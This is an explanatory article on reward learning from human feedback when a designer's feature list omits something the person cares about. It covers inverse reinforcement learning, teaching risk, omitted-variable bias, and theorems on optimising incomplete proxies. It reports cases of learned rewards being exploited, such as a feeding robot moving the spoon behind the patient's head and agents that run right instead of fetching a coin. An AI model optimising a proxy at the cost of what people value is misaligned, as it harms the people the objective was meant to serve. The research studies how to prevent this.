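# Learning preferences that the designer's features cannot express

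## How does feedback reach a learner through a set of features?

Reward learning is a family of methods for inferring what a person wants from their behaviour or judgments. Without it, a programmer has to write down the objective, and for many tasks nobody knows how. Abbeel and Ng (2004) give the example of motorway driving in *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. A driver weighs following distance against speed, choice of lane and the nearness of pedestrians. Although Abbeel and Ng were competent drivers, they did not believe they could state those trade-offs as numbers. It was much easier to show a computer how they drove. Engineers have since applied the same idea to household robots, recommender systems and chatbots.

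Many of these methods describe each option by a short list of measurements, called features, and use feedback to learn how much weight to give each one. Feedback can change these weights but cannot add a missing feature, and people often care about things that no designer thought to list.

### A robot, a cup and a laptop

Suppose a robot arm carries cups from a shelf to a kitchen table where a laptop stands. The arm's software computes the cup's distance from the table and its distance from the laptop. The user wants the cup to travel low and to stay away from both the laptop and people's bodies, but the software computes nothing about people. This example is simplified from *Quantifying Hypothesis Space Misspecification in Learning from Human-Robot Demonstrations and Physical Corrections* (Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues, 2020).

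A state is a snapshot of the arm and the objects around it, and a trajectory is a sequence of states. A feature turns a state into a number. *Inducing Structure in Reward Learning by Learning Features* (Bobu, Wiggert and colleagues, 2022) gives formulas for all three of the user's concerns. The table feature is the height of the gripper above the table. The laptop feature is max(0.3 − d, 0), where d is the horizontal distance in metres between gripper and laptop, so it is 0.3 directly over the laptop and falls to zero 30 centimetres away. The feature for people is similar, but its zone reaches three times as far in front of a person as to the side. In the running example, nobody has thought of this last feature, although its formula is easy to write.

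The learner's estimate of what the user wants takes the form of a reward, a score for each state. The usual choice is a weighted sum of the features:

R(s) = w·φ(s) = w₁φ₁(s) + w₂φ₂(s) + … + wₖφₖ(s)

Here φ(s) is the list of k feature values and w is the list of weights. The reward for a trajectory ξ is R(ξ) = w·Φ(ξ), where Φ(ξ) is the list of feature totals over ξ. A negative weight on the laptop feature means that closeness to the laptop is bad. The designer fixes φ in advance and learning changes only w, so the learner can represent only the rewards that some choice of w produces. This set of rewards is its hypothesis space. This old form is still in use. *Asking Smarter Questions* (Merker, Walker and Bobu, 2026) applies it to a coffee-carrying arm whose features include distances to a laptop, a table and a person.

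### What a learner can infer from one choice

*Unified Learning from Demonstrations, Corrections, and Preferences during Physical Human-Robot Interaction* (Mehta and Losey, 2022) describes three kinds of feedback a person can give a robot arm. In a demonstration, the person guides the arm by hand through the whole task. In a correction, the arm moves on its own and the person pushes or twists it to fix one part of the motion. In a comparison, the person watches two or more trajectories and says which is best.

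*Reward-rational (implicit) choice* (Jeon, Milli and Dragan, 2020) showed that all of these kinds of feedback can be described as a person picking an option from a set and tending to pick options with high reward. For a comparison, the set is the two trajectories shown. For a demonstration, it is every trajectory the person could have produced, and for a correction, every push she could have given. Switching the robot off is a choice of the trajectory that halts over the one the robot was about to complete. The paper also cautions that when the options are not listed, nobody observes the set, so the designer can get it wrong, which makes the inference less accurate.

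People do not always pick the best option, so the learner needs a model of how choices relate to reward. The standard one is the Boltzmann choice model, in which the probability of an option is proportional to the exponential of its scaled reward:

P(option) = exp(β·R(option)) / sum of exp(β·R) over all options in the set

The scale β is the rationality parameter. At β = 0 the person chooses at random, and as β grows she gets closer to always choosing the best option. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026) traces the model to the psychologist R. Duncan Luce's 1959 work and points out that it describes a person who fails to optimise perfectly, not one who is still learning what she wants. Jeon and colleagues derive the model by supposing that a person settles for options that are, on average, within some margin of the best. The distribution that assumes nothing further about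 her is the Boltzmann distribution, and a wider margin means a smaller β. Doubling every weight while halving β leaves all the probabilities unchanged, so values of β can be compared only once the designer fixes the overall size of w.

With two options the formula reduces to the Bradley-Terry model, in which only the difference in reward matters:

P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−β·(R(A) − R(B))))

This small example illustrates the arithmetic with invented numbers. Each route has ten recorded states, and the robot's software does not compute the quantity in the last column.

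| Route | Total height above table | Total closeness to laptop | Total closeness to a person |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2.0 | 0.5 | 0 |
| B | 1.0 | 1.5 | 0 |
| C | 2.0 | 0.5 | 1.8 |

Suppose the learner starts with two equally likely hypotheses. The first, "laptop matters more", has weights of −1 on height and −2 on laptop closeness. Route A then scores −2.0 − 1.0 = −3, and route B scores −1.0 − 3.0 = −4. With β = 1, the probability that the user prefers A is 1/(1 + e⁻¹), or about 73%. With β = 3, it would be about 95%. The second hypothesis, "height matters more", has weights of −2 on height and −1 on laptop closeness. Route A then scores −4.5 and route B scores −3.5, so with β = 1 the probability that the user prefers A is about 27%.

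The user chooses A. Bayes' rule multiplies the starting probability of each hypothesis by the probability that she would choose A if it were true, then rescales the results to sum to 100%. This raises the probability that laptop closeness matters more from 50% to 73%. A second, independent answer of the same kind would raise it to 88%. If her answers contained no noise, choosing A would rule out every pair of weights that penalises height more heavily than laptop closeness. Geometrically, such a comparison divides the space of possible weights with a flat plane and discards one side.

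When she next compares A with C, she prefers A without hesitation, because C brings the cup close to her face. But A and C have the same height total and the same laptop total, so their rewards are equal under every possible w, and the model gives each a probability of one half. Bayes' rule then multiplies the probability of every hypothesis by the same number, so the belief does not change. Merker and colleagues state that, in general, an answer to one of their own queries carries no information when the two trajectories agree on the features that enter the model.

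Corrections also reach the learner only through the features. In the method Bobu and colleagues describe in their 2022 paper, the software spreads the user's push smoothly over the rest of the route to produce a deformed trajectory. It then changes the weights in proportion to the difference between the feature totals of the deformed and original trajectories. A push that moves the cup away from the user's face therefore affects the weights only through its effects on height and distance from the laptop.

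### Matching feature totals

Inferring a reward from observed behaviour is called inverse reinforcement learning (IRL), because ordinary reinforcement learning derives behaviour from a reward. Abbeel and Ng's method assumes that the reward is linear in the features, with weights w. Let μ be the feature totals that a way of behaving produces on average, with later steps discounted. The expected reward of that behaviour is then w·μ. Two behaviours with the same μ therefore have the same expected reward whatever w is, and if their totals differ by at most ε, their expected rewards differ by at most ε for any w of length one or less. A learner can thus do about as well as the expert by copying the expert's feature totals, without learning the expert's weights.

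The algorithm repeats two steps. It finds the weights under which the expert beats every behaviour found so far by the widest margin, then computes the best behaviour for those weights. It stops when the margin is small. In a driving simulator, two minutes of demonstration were enough to reproduce five driving styles, including one that hit as many other cars as possible. The features were the car's lane and the distance to the nearest car in that lane.

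The guarantee depends on the expert's reward being linear in the listed features. A robot could match the cup owner's totals for height and laptop closeness exactly and still carry the cup past her face. Abbeel and Ng also cover imperfect lists: if the true reward equals a linear part plus some leftover, the learner falls short of the expert by at most an amount proportional to the leftover's largest value. This bound is reassuring when the omissions are minor, but it allows a lot of harm if she cares strongly about keeping the cup away from her face.

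Matching feature totals also leaves an ambiguity. Many weightings make the same behaviour optimal (with all weights at zero, any behaviour is), and many mixtures of behaviour produce the same totals. *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Ziebart, Maas and colleagues, 2008) addresses this by choosing, among all the distributions over paths that match the observed totals, the one with the highest entropy, which adds no preference beyond what the totals require. The result is the Boltzmann model with β = 1. The fitting procedure is simple in principle. It compares the totals in the demonstrations with the totals the current weights predict, shifts the weights to shrink the gap, and repeats until they agree.

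Ziebart and colleagues fitted this model to more than 100,000 miles of routes driven by 25 taxi drivers in Pittsburgh. They described each route by 22 counts, which covered the miles driven by road type, speed and number of lanes, and the number of turns of each kind. On trips held back for testing, the model's most likely route shared an average of 79% of its distance with the route the driver took, against 72% for a model that favoured the fastest route. The model always gives two routes with identical counts the same probability. A driver who avoids a street because of its potholes affects the weights only to the extent that potholed streets differ from others in lanes, speed, road type or turns. We can't tell from the score how much of the remaining 21% comes from such omissions and how much from drivers' inconsistency.

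### Why designers keep the list short

A longer list of features would leave out less, but the learner would need more feedback. Abbeel and Ng note that one feature for every combination of state and action could express any reward. The number of demonstrations that suffices for their guarantee grows with k·log(2k/δ), where k is the number of features and δ is the accepted chance of failure. At δ = 0.05, going from 3 features to 30 multiplies that number by about fifteen. They also ran tests in a simulated grid world with 64 features, of which about one in ten carried any reward. The algorithm needed fewer demonstrations when they specified which features those were.

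The penalty for adding features is not always so steep. Ziebart and colleagues point out that the error in estimating feature totals grows only with the logarithm of the number of features. But people will answer only so many questions, and Bıyık, Huynh and colleagues (2020) observe in *Active Preference-Based Gaussian Process Regression for Reward Learning* that a comparison yields at most one bit of information. Without a feature list, a single demonstration of keeping the cup away from the laptop fits too many explanations. Bobu and colleagues (2022) suggest that the person may have been keeping the cup upright, or may just like curved paths. A short feature list rules out such alternatives before the feedback begins, but it also rules out some true explanations.

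### Four reasons why choices and reward disagree

Sometimes the robot behaves badly after training, or the user's choices seem inconsistent with the learned reward. At least four problems could cause this, and they need different fixes.

The feature may be missing: it matters to the person and the learner cannot compute it from its feature set. Distance from people is missing for the cup robot. More comparisons or demonstrations of the usual kind do not help, since no weighting of height and laptop closeness expresses the preference. (Teaching risk, a measure of how much of the true reward lies in directions the learner cannot see, puts a number on the loss.)

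A feature can also be present but underspecified, meaning that the feedback so far gives little evidence about its weight. *Robots That Know What to Ask* (Merker, Walker and Bobu, 2026) describes a user who demonstrates carrying a coffee cup and concentrates on keeping it upright, so that its distance from the laptop varies from one demonstration to the next. She cares about the laptop too, but controlling everything at once is hard. The demonstrations alone can't show whether she was inattentive or indifferent to the laptop, because any weight on laptop distance explains them equally well. Here more feedback does help if it concerns the laptop, because the software already measures the distance and lacks only evidence about its weight.

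In other cases the reward has the right measurements but combines them in the wrong form. *Context Matters* (Forsey-Smerek, Shah and Bobu, 2025) gives the example of a cup whose distance from a laptop matters more the fuller it is. A linear reward can include both closeness and fullness, but it penalises moving ten centimetres nearer by the same amount whether the cup is full or empty. The product of closeness and fullness would express the preference, and the software can compute it from the features it already has. Bıyık and colleagues found the same thing in a mini-golf task with eight targets. Speed and angle are enough to describe any ranking of the targets if the reward may be nonlinear, while a linear reward would need several more features, such as the distance to each target. A more flexible formula fixes these cases without a new sensor. If the robot cannot tell how full the cup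 is, however, fullness is a missing feature, and changing the formula alone will not supply it.

Finally, the person may make random errors, such as letting her hand wobble during a demonstration or pressing the wrong button. The Boltzmann model is designed to account for such errors, and they average out as feedback accumulates. In one test in Bobu and colleagues' 2020 paper, the robot still learned the right weights from a person's imperfect demonstration of keeping the cup near the table, though with less certainty than from a flawless one. But a careful choice made for a reason outside the feature set can be just as improbable under the model as a careless one, so some methods infer β from the person's input instead of fixing it beforehand.

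## What does the learner conclude when a feature that matters is missing?

The cup robot cannot represent its user's wish to keep the cup away from people, so it fits her feedback as well as it can using only weights on height and laptop distance. How much harm this does depends on how much of what she cares about lies outside the feature set, and on whether the missing feature was correlated with the known ones while she was giving feedback.

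### Teaching risk

Haug, Tschiatschek and Singla (2018), in *Teaching Inverse Reinforcement Learners via Features and Demonstrations*, devised a measure of how much of the reward the learner cannot see. They assume that the true reward is a weighted sum of features, w*·φ(s), where the weight vector w* has length one, and that the learner receives Aφ(s) instead of φ(s). In the simplest case, the matrix A deletes some of the features, but it can also blend them.

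Some changes in φ make no difference to Aφ. If A deletes the person feature, the cup can move towards someone's face at a fixed height and a fixed distance from the laptop, and Aφ stays exactly the same. The directions with this property form the kernel of A. Teaching risk is the most true reward that a step of length one in such a direction can gain:

ρ(A; w*) = max of w*·v over all v with Av = 0 and ‖v‖ ≤ 1

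This equals the length of w*'s component in the kernel. It is 0 when the reward doesn't depend on the hidden directions and 1 when it depends only on them.

As an invented example, suppose the three features are how low the cup travels, its distance from the laptop and its distance from the nearest person, with more of each being better. Their true weights are 0.48, 0.36 and 0.80, whose squares sum to 1. The robot lacks the person feature, so the kernel is the person axis and the teaching risk is 0.80. Suppose two policies (rules for choosing an action in each state) have the same totals for height and laptop distance but differ by 2 units in distance from the person. The robot has no basis for preferring either one, though their true rewards differ by 0.80 × 2 = 1.6. If the laptop feature were missing instead, the risk would be 0.36, and a 2-unit difference in laptop distance would change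 the true reward by 0.72.

The main theorem in the paper applies to learners that copy an expert's feature totals, as Abbeel and Ng's does. Suppose the learner matches the teacher's totals, as they appear through A, to within ε. Then the true rewards of the two policies differ by less than

ε/σ(A) + ρ(A; w*)·D

where D is the largest distance between the feature totals of any two policies, and σ(A) is the smallest factor by which A stretches any direction at right angles to the kernel. More demonstrations shrink ε. They do nothing to ρ, which changes only when A does, for instance when someone adds a sensor.

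A small example in the paper shows that the worst case can happen. Five cells stand in a row, with true rewards proportional to −1, −0.5, 0, 0.5 and 1 from left to right. The agent starts in a random cell and must move one cell left or right at every step. The learner can observe only whether the agent is in the middle cell. The best policy moves right and then alternates between cells 4 and 5, averaging 0.75 per step once it arrives. The worst policy moves left and then alternates between cells 1 and 2, averaging −0.75. Both spend the same expected time in the middle cell, so a learner that copies the teacher's totals could adopt either, even after flawless demonstrations of the best policy. The teaching risk here is 1, because the one cell the learner can recognise carries no reward.

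A teacher who knew that the learner lacked a feature could limit the damage by demonstrating a worse policy. If she goes to the middle and then alternates between cells 3 and 4, the only other deterministic policy with matching totals alternates between cells 3 and 2. The learner then averages either 0.25 or −0.25, so it loses the chance of the best outcome but avoids the worst.

Haug and colleagues also prove that whenever the teaching risk is above zero, the truly best policy is suboptimal under every reward the learner can represent, except the trivial one that scores everything equally. A user who demonstrates exactly what she wants therefore appears to the learner to be making a mistake. The apparent mistake is small when the risk is small, because under some reward the learner can represent, the truly best policy falls short of the optimum by at most D·‖A‖·ρ/√(1 − ρ²), where ‖A‖ is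 the largest factor by which A stretches any direction.

The proof assumes that the set of achievable feature totals has a smooth boundary. But with finitely many states and actions, that set is a polytope, which has corners, and a policy at a corner can be the best one for a range of weights. The user's favourite route may therefore also be the best route on height and laptop distance alone, in which case nothing in her demonstrations would show that a feature is missing.

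The bound is also pessimistic. Haug and colleagues ran simulations in grids with 100 features, giving the learner a random matrix A with 1 to 100 rows. As the teaching risk fell, the learner's performance varied less, but learners often did well even when the risk was fairly high. This happened especially when later rewards counted almost as much as early ones, because the learner then only needed to know of some rewarding place, however distant. Teaching risk is therefore better used to gauge how much the learner could lose than to predict how much it will lose. Calculating it also requires the true weights, so the robot can't use it to detect that a feature is missing.

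### Credit goes to the wrong feature

A missing feature still affects the feedback, and the learner has to explain that feedback with the features it has. This is easiest to see with ratings. Suppose the user rates many routes, each rating equals the true reward plus a random error, and the software fits weights by least squares, which minimises the sum of squared errors. The person usually sits near the laptop, so routes that avoid one tend to avoid the other. Say that

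person distance = 0.5 × laptop distance + noise

where the noise is independent of the two known features. Substituting this into the true reward gives

0.48 × lowness + 0.36 × laptop distance + 0.80 × (0.5 × laptop distance + noise)
= 0.48 × lowness + 0.76 × laptop distance + 0.80 × noise

With enough ratings, the software learns a laptop weight of 0.76, more than twice the true one, because it includes 0.40 that should be attributed to the person. The remaining 0.80 × noise looks like inconsistency in the user's ratings.

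No laptop weight would predict the ratings better than 0.76 for routes in this kitchen with the person in the usual seat. But if the person moves to the other side of the table, each unit of distance from the laptop brings the cup half a unit closer to the person. The robot still scores that unit as a gain of 0.76, when its real effect is 0.36 − 0.40 = −0.04. Each time the robot takes a detour to avoid the laptop, it makes the user slightly worse off.

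Statisticians call this omitted-variable bias. The learned weight equals the feature's own weight plus the missing feature's weight times the slope that links the two. The bias can hide a preference as well as inflate one. If the slope in the recorded routes had been −0.45, the two effects would have cancelled and the robot would have concluded that the user did not care about the laptop. If the slope is zero, the missing feature adds noise but no bias. *Estimating Wage Disparities Using Foundation Models* (2024) derives a similar condition for a learned summary of workers' job histories. The pay gap estimated from the summary is unbiased if what the summary discards about pay is unrelated to the worker's group, and vice versa.

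Varying the conditions would correct the laptop weight but teach the robot nothing about people. If the user rated half the routes with the person on one side and half with the person on the other, the slopes of 0.5 and −0.5 would cancel and the laptop weight would return to 0.36. Adding the missing feature later does not immediately correct the weights either, because the old data may contain few cases that separate it from the laptop. For two normally distributed factors, such as an answer's truthfulness and how well it follows instructions, *Preference Learning for AI Alignment* (2025) gives the chance that a comparison sets one against the other as 1/2 − arcsin(r)/π, where r is their correlation. That is 50% for unrelated factors and about 14% at a correlation of 0.9.

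Something similar happens when people choose with the future in mind. In *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends*, Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2025) imagine an assistant that watches Alice choose vegetables over ice cream. She may enjoy vegetables, or dislike them and eat them for her health. A standard learner compares only the rewards within the short stretches of behaviour it is shown, so it attributes any value she places on her future health to the vegetables themselves.

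The mathematical example has three states. An agent can stay in a common state with reward 0, or try to pass through an intermediate state with reward −1 to reach a goal with a large reward. After the goal it returns to the common state, usually for a long time. If people's choices between single moves reflect where each state leads, the standard method, given unlimited comparisons, learns each state's long-run value and treats it as immediate reward. An agent that maximises this learned reward stays in the intermediate state forever and receives −1 per step, the worst possible average. The learner can give every state its own reward, so the error comes from the choice model, not the feature set.

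### More data makes the learner surer

A Bayesian learner usually becomes confident even when a feature is missing. Suppose the software considers two hypotheses about the laptop weight, the correct 0.36 and the inflated 0.76. The user repeatedly chooses between two routes, one of which is a unit further from the laptop and, because of the seating, half a unit further from the person. The true difference in reward is 0.76, so with β = 1 she picks the further route 68% of the time. The inflated weight also predicts 68%. The correct weight predicts 59%, because the learner lacks the person term that would raise the prediction to 68%.

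On average, each answer multiplies the odds in favour of the wrong weight by about 1.018, and this small effect compounds. If the two hypotheses start equally likely, the odds are typically about 6 to 1 for the wrong weight after 100 answers and more than 8,000 to 1 after 500.

The general result is a theorem that Berk published in 1966. As *Singular Equilibrium and Selection of Narratives* (2026) states it, a Bayesian's belief eventually concentrates on the hypotheses closest to the truth, whether or not any of them is true. Closeness is measured by Kullback-Leibler divergence, which is the logarithm of the ratio between an answer's true probability and its probability under the hypothesis, averaged over the answers that actually occur. When one hypothesis is closer than another, the gap between their log-probabilities grows roughly in proportion to the amount of data, so the odds in its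 favor grow exponentially. If the link between the two distances is noisy, no laptop weight fits exactly, but the belief still narrows around the best available one, so a narrow belief is not evidence that any of the weights is right.

This version of the theorem assumes that the learner's actions do not affect the data. When they do, the closest hypothesis can depend on what the learner does. A robot that asks only about routes on the laptop's side of the table will converge on a different weight from one that asks about both sides.

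*Preference-Based Reward Learning under Partial Observability with Inexact Dynamics* (2026) reports a simulation of a closely related problem, in which the features are distorted rather than missing. Simulated users compared trajectories using five correct features, while the learner fitted a Bradley-Terry model to slightly wrong values of the same features. More comparisons reduced the statistical error, but the effect of the fixed error in the features remained. Experiments with robots fitted to real people's corrections also show such unintended learning, and they are more useful for working out how to detect it.

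### What happens when a machine optimises the wrong reward

A wrong weight may do little harm while the robot stays close to the routes people showed it, but it can do more when the robot searches widely for the highest-scoring behaviour. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2020), in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, analyse this in a model without learning. A person cares about several features of the world (the paper calls them attributes) and gives a machine a proxy, an objective that includes only some of them. More of any feature is better for the person, but all the features draw on the same limited resources, and each has a lowest possible value.

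If the machine's optimisation converges, every feature missing from the proxy ends at its lowest possible value. Suppose a missing feature were still above that value. The machine could reduce it slightly and use the freed resources to increase a feature that the proxy includes. This would raise the proxy, so the optimisation would not have converged.

The paper's example is a recommender system whose designers care about advertising revenue, the quality of engagement, the diversity of content and the well-being of the community. True utility is the sum of the four, and their squares can sum to at most 100. Revenue is easy to measure, engagement and diversity take more effort, and well-being is the hardest. The designers put only revenue and engagement into the proxy. Let each feature have a lowest value of 0, and let the system start with high diversity and well-being:

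| State | Revenue | Engagement | Diversity | Well-being | Proxy | True utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1 | 1 | 7 | 7 | 2 | 16 |
| Best possible | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 10 | 20 |
| Highest proxy | 7.1 | 7.1 | 0 | 0 | 14.1 | 14.1 |

If the system raises revenue and engagement together and lets the other two fall together, it passes through the best possible state. Utility climbs from 16 to 20 and then drops to 14.1, but the proxy rises throughout, so someone watching only the proxy would not notice the drop.

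The loss is modest because diversity and well-being cannot go below zero. With three of the four features in the proxy, optimisation ends at a utility of 17.3, above the starting point. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's better-known result, that optimising an incomplete proxy can make true utility arbitrarily low, requires further conditions.

The first condition is that a missing feature can fall far enough. The second, which they call compactness, concerns trade-offs between features. For any level of utility u, the states that satisfy the resource limit and reach at least u must form a closed and bounded set. Loosely, going far enough in any direction must lead to a state that either exceeds the resource limit or is worse than u. They prove that compactness holds if and only if, for every incomplete proxy and every u, optimisation eventually pushes true utility down to u or below, provided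 that a missing feature's lowest value is low enough.

The recommender's resource limit would prevent this collapse even without the floor at zero. A diversity of −5 uses as much of a sum-of-squares budget as +5 does, so the machine gains nothing by going below zero. The collapse requires a limit under which lowering a feature always frees resources. *Against Proxy Optimization* (Neth, 2026) gives an example with two features, happiness x and beauty y. True utility is x + y, the proxy is x alone, and the limit is 2ˣ + 2ʸ ≤ 20. If beauty cannot go below 0, optimisation ends with utility at about 4.25, against a best possible 6.64. If beauty could fall to −10, happiness would rise only to 4.32 and utility would end near −5.7. At −100, utility would end near −95.7. Happiness can never rise above about 4.32, but the machine keeps lowering beauty for smaller and smaller gains.

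Neth thinks compactness is the wrong condition, for two reasons. First, it does not guarantee harm, since the lowest values may be high enough to prevent it. In the two-feature example with a floor of 0, a world that starts at (2, 2), with a utility of 4, ends up slightly better off. Second, compactness rules out any utility function with a limit to how bad things can get, although proxies can clearly fail under those too.

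Neth proposes a different condition, Actual Balance. It holds if some missing feature is above its minimum today and every possible state in which that feature hits its minimum is worse than today. Optimising the proxy then eventually leaves the person worse off than doing nothing. This condition seems more useful to check in practice because it concerns the present state and not infinitely bad ones. It is sufficient but not necessary. The recommender doesn't meet it, since a system with no diversity could still reach a utility of 17.3 by balancing the other three features. Yet optimising revenue and engagement still lowers utility from 16 to 14.1.

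### Changing the objective along the way

The bad outcome comes from optimising one fixed proxy. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also consider a person who checks in at regular intervals and can replace the proxy or switch the machine off. They define a feature's sensitivity as the utility gained by allocating slightly more of the shared resources to it. In the recommender's starting state, sensitivity is 0.5 for revenue and engagement and about 0.07 for diversity and well-being.

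If the proxy contains the most sensitive features and the machine wastes nothing, then any small improvement in the proxy provably also improves true utility. Revenue and engagement are therefore the right pair to start with. When the system reaches the best possible state, all four sensitivities are equal, and the person should stop it. If she checked late and found revenue and engagement at 6 and diversity and well-being at 3.7, she could switch the proxy to diversity and well-being, and utility would rise again.

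The guarantee depends on the machine moving slowly compared with how often the person checks, and on it not being wasteful. A machine that might destroy a lot of diversity for a little revenue is safe only if she switches it off immediately. A stronger result holds if the machine can hold constant every feature outside the proxy. She then puts the most and least sensitive features in the proxy at each step, and the process converges to the best possible state. These results assume compactness, utility without increasing returns, and a resource limit with a similarly regular shape.

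Neth objects that this requires the person to measure every feature and its sensitivity, when they used a proxy because measurement was difficult. The objection fully applies to the cup robot, whose user can see that a route is bad but cannot put distance from people into the objective until the software computes it. Neth suggests a less demanding approach, which is to stop whenever things are getting worse and then look for a better proxy. This needs only a rough sense of whether life is improving, although that can be hard to judge when the harm is delayed or has other causes.

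### How far do these results extend?

Optimisation can go badly even when the proxy includes every feature. In *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment*, Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues (2026) study proxies that increase with everything people care about but trade the features off at the wrong rates. A machine optimising such a proxy ends at a state where no feature can rise without another falling. Cross and colleagues prove that some such proxy leads to utility at or below a given level if and only if at least one of these states has utility that low. In the recommender example, one of these states is (10, 0, 0, 0), with a utility of 10. So some proxy that rewards all four features does worse than the utility of 14.1 that results from leaving two of them out. Cross and colleagues prove that such proxies exist but leave open how likely training is to produce one.

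The harm from an error also depends on how the machine optimises. *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (2026) examines policy-gradient training, which gradually makes high-scoring outputs more likely. The familiar danger is a bad output that scores higher than the best one, but a bad output with a middling score can also do harm if it is common at the start of training, because progress may stall around it. *Take Goodhart Seriously* (2025) looks at the size of the errors. If extreme errors are common enough compared with extreme values of the true goal, selecting for ever higher proxy scores stops helping, and if they are even more common, it makes the outcome worse.

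Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, ask how much information about people's preferences a safe objective must contain when the machine is extremely capable. Their lower bound on this amount grows as individual outcomes become harder to bring about reliably, because the objective must then identify many safe alternatives. They argue that the amount is prohibitive in realistic settings. The proof assumes that the reward of one outcome gives no information about the reward of another or, in a second version, that it does so only within known groups of outcomes. Features provide the kind of generalisation that this assumption excludes. If the true reward were a weighted sum of three known features, three numbers would specify it. The bound is therefore most worrying when nobody knows which features would make people's preferences simple to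 describe.

The same paper also proves that limited optimisation can help. Under a mild condition, however little information the designer can convey, some proxy improves on uninformed behaviour if a penalty keeps the machine close enough to that behaviour. Similarly, the recommender that stops at (5, 5, 5, 5) raises utility from 16 to 20, even though its proxy omits half of what matters.

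## Does learning the features from data remove the limit?

The cup robot has no feature for people because the designer who wrote its feature list by hand didn't think to include one. A neural network could instead take the raw state as input, such as the arm's joint angles and the positions of nearby objects, and compute whatever quantities best explain the user's feedback. The designer would no longer have to think of every feature in advance, but this doesn't help when the raw state lacks the relevant information. It also makes feedback harder to interpret, because a flexible network can explain the same choices in many more ways.

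### From constructed features to raw states

Early methods automated only part of the designer's job. *Feature Construction for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Levine, Popović and Koltun, 2010) introduced FIRL, an algorithm that starts from a large collection of simple features and joins the relevant ones with a logical "and". In a highway simulation, one expert drove fast but avoided speeding in the right-hand lane, a rule that depends on speed and lane together. FIRL's driver averaged a speed of 2.31, close to the expert's 2.41, and mispredicted the expert 22.9% of the time. The driver from Abbeel and Ng's method, which cannot build new features, averaged 1.05 and mispredicted the expert 38.6% of the time.

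In *Bayesian Nonparametric Feature Construction for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Choi and Kim (2013) allowed several of these composite features to apply in the same state, which made the results more compact. In one grid world, being near an object of the first colour was good if an object of the second colour was also close, and bad otherwise. Their algorithm captured this with 4 features, while FIRL produced 21. But they assumed that an expert supplies every simple feature that could matter. Their list for San Francisco taxi drivers covered road type, speed limit, number of lanes, one-way streets and the angle of each turn. Like Ziebart and colleagues' list, it left out potholes. Constructing features therefore fixes a reward that has the wrong form, but it can't supply a measurement missing from the expert's list.

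The next step was to make the reward more flexible. *Nonlinear Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Gaussian Processes* (Levine, Popovic and Koltun, 2011) learned the reward as a nonlinear function of the given features, and *Maximum Entropy Deep Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2015) used a neural network for the same purpose. Deep IRL methods could then drop the designer's features and learn features from the raw state instead.

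Mehta and Losey apply this idea to a robot arm that learns from only a few inputs. Their software generates smooth random variations of the trajectory a person demonstrated, then uses the Boltzmann model to train a network to score the person's version above the variations. Corrections and comparisons supply further pairs of better and worse trajectories. The final reward is the average of three such networks.

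They compared this method with one that learns weights for a fixed feature list. Simulated users gave a real robot arm 20 inputs on each of three tasks: staying close to a table, avoiding a laptop and keeping a cup upright. When the list was complete, the network did no better than the fixed list on any task and worse on the cup task. When the list lacked the feature that mattered, the network did better on the laptop and cup tasks, and there was no significant difference on the table task. In another test, with 500 simulated users and one of three features removed, the feature-based learner got worse as people answered more questions, because it treated their answers as evidence about the two features it had.

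Mehta and Losey also asked five people to each teach an arm to reach a goal while staying away from that person, the preference that the cup robot cannot represent. After six inputs, their method came closer to the ideal route than three other methods that also lacked predefined features. This is encouraging, but if the person stands still, the network can succeed by learning to avoid one region of space, so the result doesn't show that the arm would keep its distance if the person moved.

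### What the inputs leave out

A network that receives the same input in two situations must give them the same reward, however many layers it has. If the cup robot tracks its joints, the cup and the laptop but not people, neither a deep network nor a weighted sum can assign different rewards to situations that differ only in where people are.

Information can also be lost between the sensor and the reward. Many systems pass camera images through a frozen encoder, a pretrained network whose weights stay fixed while the reward is learned. The encoder turns each image into an embedding, which is the reward model's only input. If a full cup and an empty cup get the same embedding, no amount of feedback can make the reward model give them different rewards. Retraining the encoder would help only if the images differ.

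In *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning*, Tien, He and colleagues (2022) measured the effect of hiding relevant information from the reward network. In a simulated task, a robot arm feeds a patient with a spoon. When the network could observe everything that affected the true reward, the resulting robot succeeded 97% of the time. When the researchers hid the information about the food, success fell to 4%. The robot brought the spoon close to the patient's mouth but spilled the food on the way.

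A robot trained directly on the true reward, with the food still hidden from it, succeeded 99% of the time. The robot could therefore feed the patient without the missing information, but the network needed it to learn the preferences. Without it, the network put weight on a joint angle and on parts of the arm's motion that did not affect the true reward. The inflated laptop weight in the cup example is the same kind of error, so replacing a weighted sum with a neural network does not prevent it.

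### Many rewards fit the same feedback

Now suppose the raw state does include people. If the user always sits in the same chair, "keep away from the person" and "keep away from the chair" fit her feedback equally well, and no short feature list has ruled out the chair in advance. This is an identification problem, because the network can represent the true reward but the feedback doesn't distinguish it from the alternatives.

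Tien and colleagues studied this problem in three simulated tasks where they knew the true reward. The tasks were reaching for a target with a two-jointed arm, the feeding task, and having a robot scratch an itch on a person's arm. For each task, they recorded 324 trajectories from an expert policy with different amounts of random action mixed in, then used the true reward to label a preference for each of the 52,326 possible pairs. They trained a reward network on these preferences and used reinforcement learning to find a policy that scored highly under it.

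| Task | Accuracy on unseen comparisons | Success with learned reward | Success with true reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reaching | 96.6% | 10% | 83% |
| Feeding | 97.6% | 60% | 99% |
| Scratching | 92.8% | 1% | 97% |

The networks predicted new preferences well, but the robots trained on them performed poorly. Each learned reward gave the bad policy trained on it a higher score than the good policy, so reinforcement learning did not cause the failure. In the feeding task, the bad policy scored 277 and the good one 124.

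The errors came from patterns in the recorded trajectories. Most trajectories approached the patient's mouth from the front, so the network learned to reward a decrease in the signed difference between the positions of the spoon and the mouth. In front of the face, this is equivalent to rewarding a decrease in distance. But the signed difference keeps falling after the spoon passes the mouth, so the robot moved the spoon behind the patient's head. In the reaching task, fast arm movement was slightly correlated with high reward, so the robot folded its arm and spun.

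A similar confusion can arise even when the reward is correct throughout training. *Exploring and Addressing Reward Confusion in Offline Preference Learning* (2024) gives the example of CoinRun, a video game in which the coin is always on the right. Agents can learn to run right instead of learning to get the coin.

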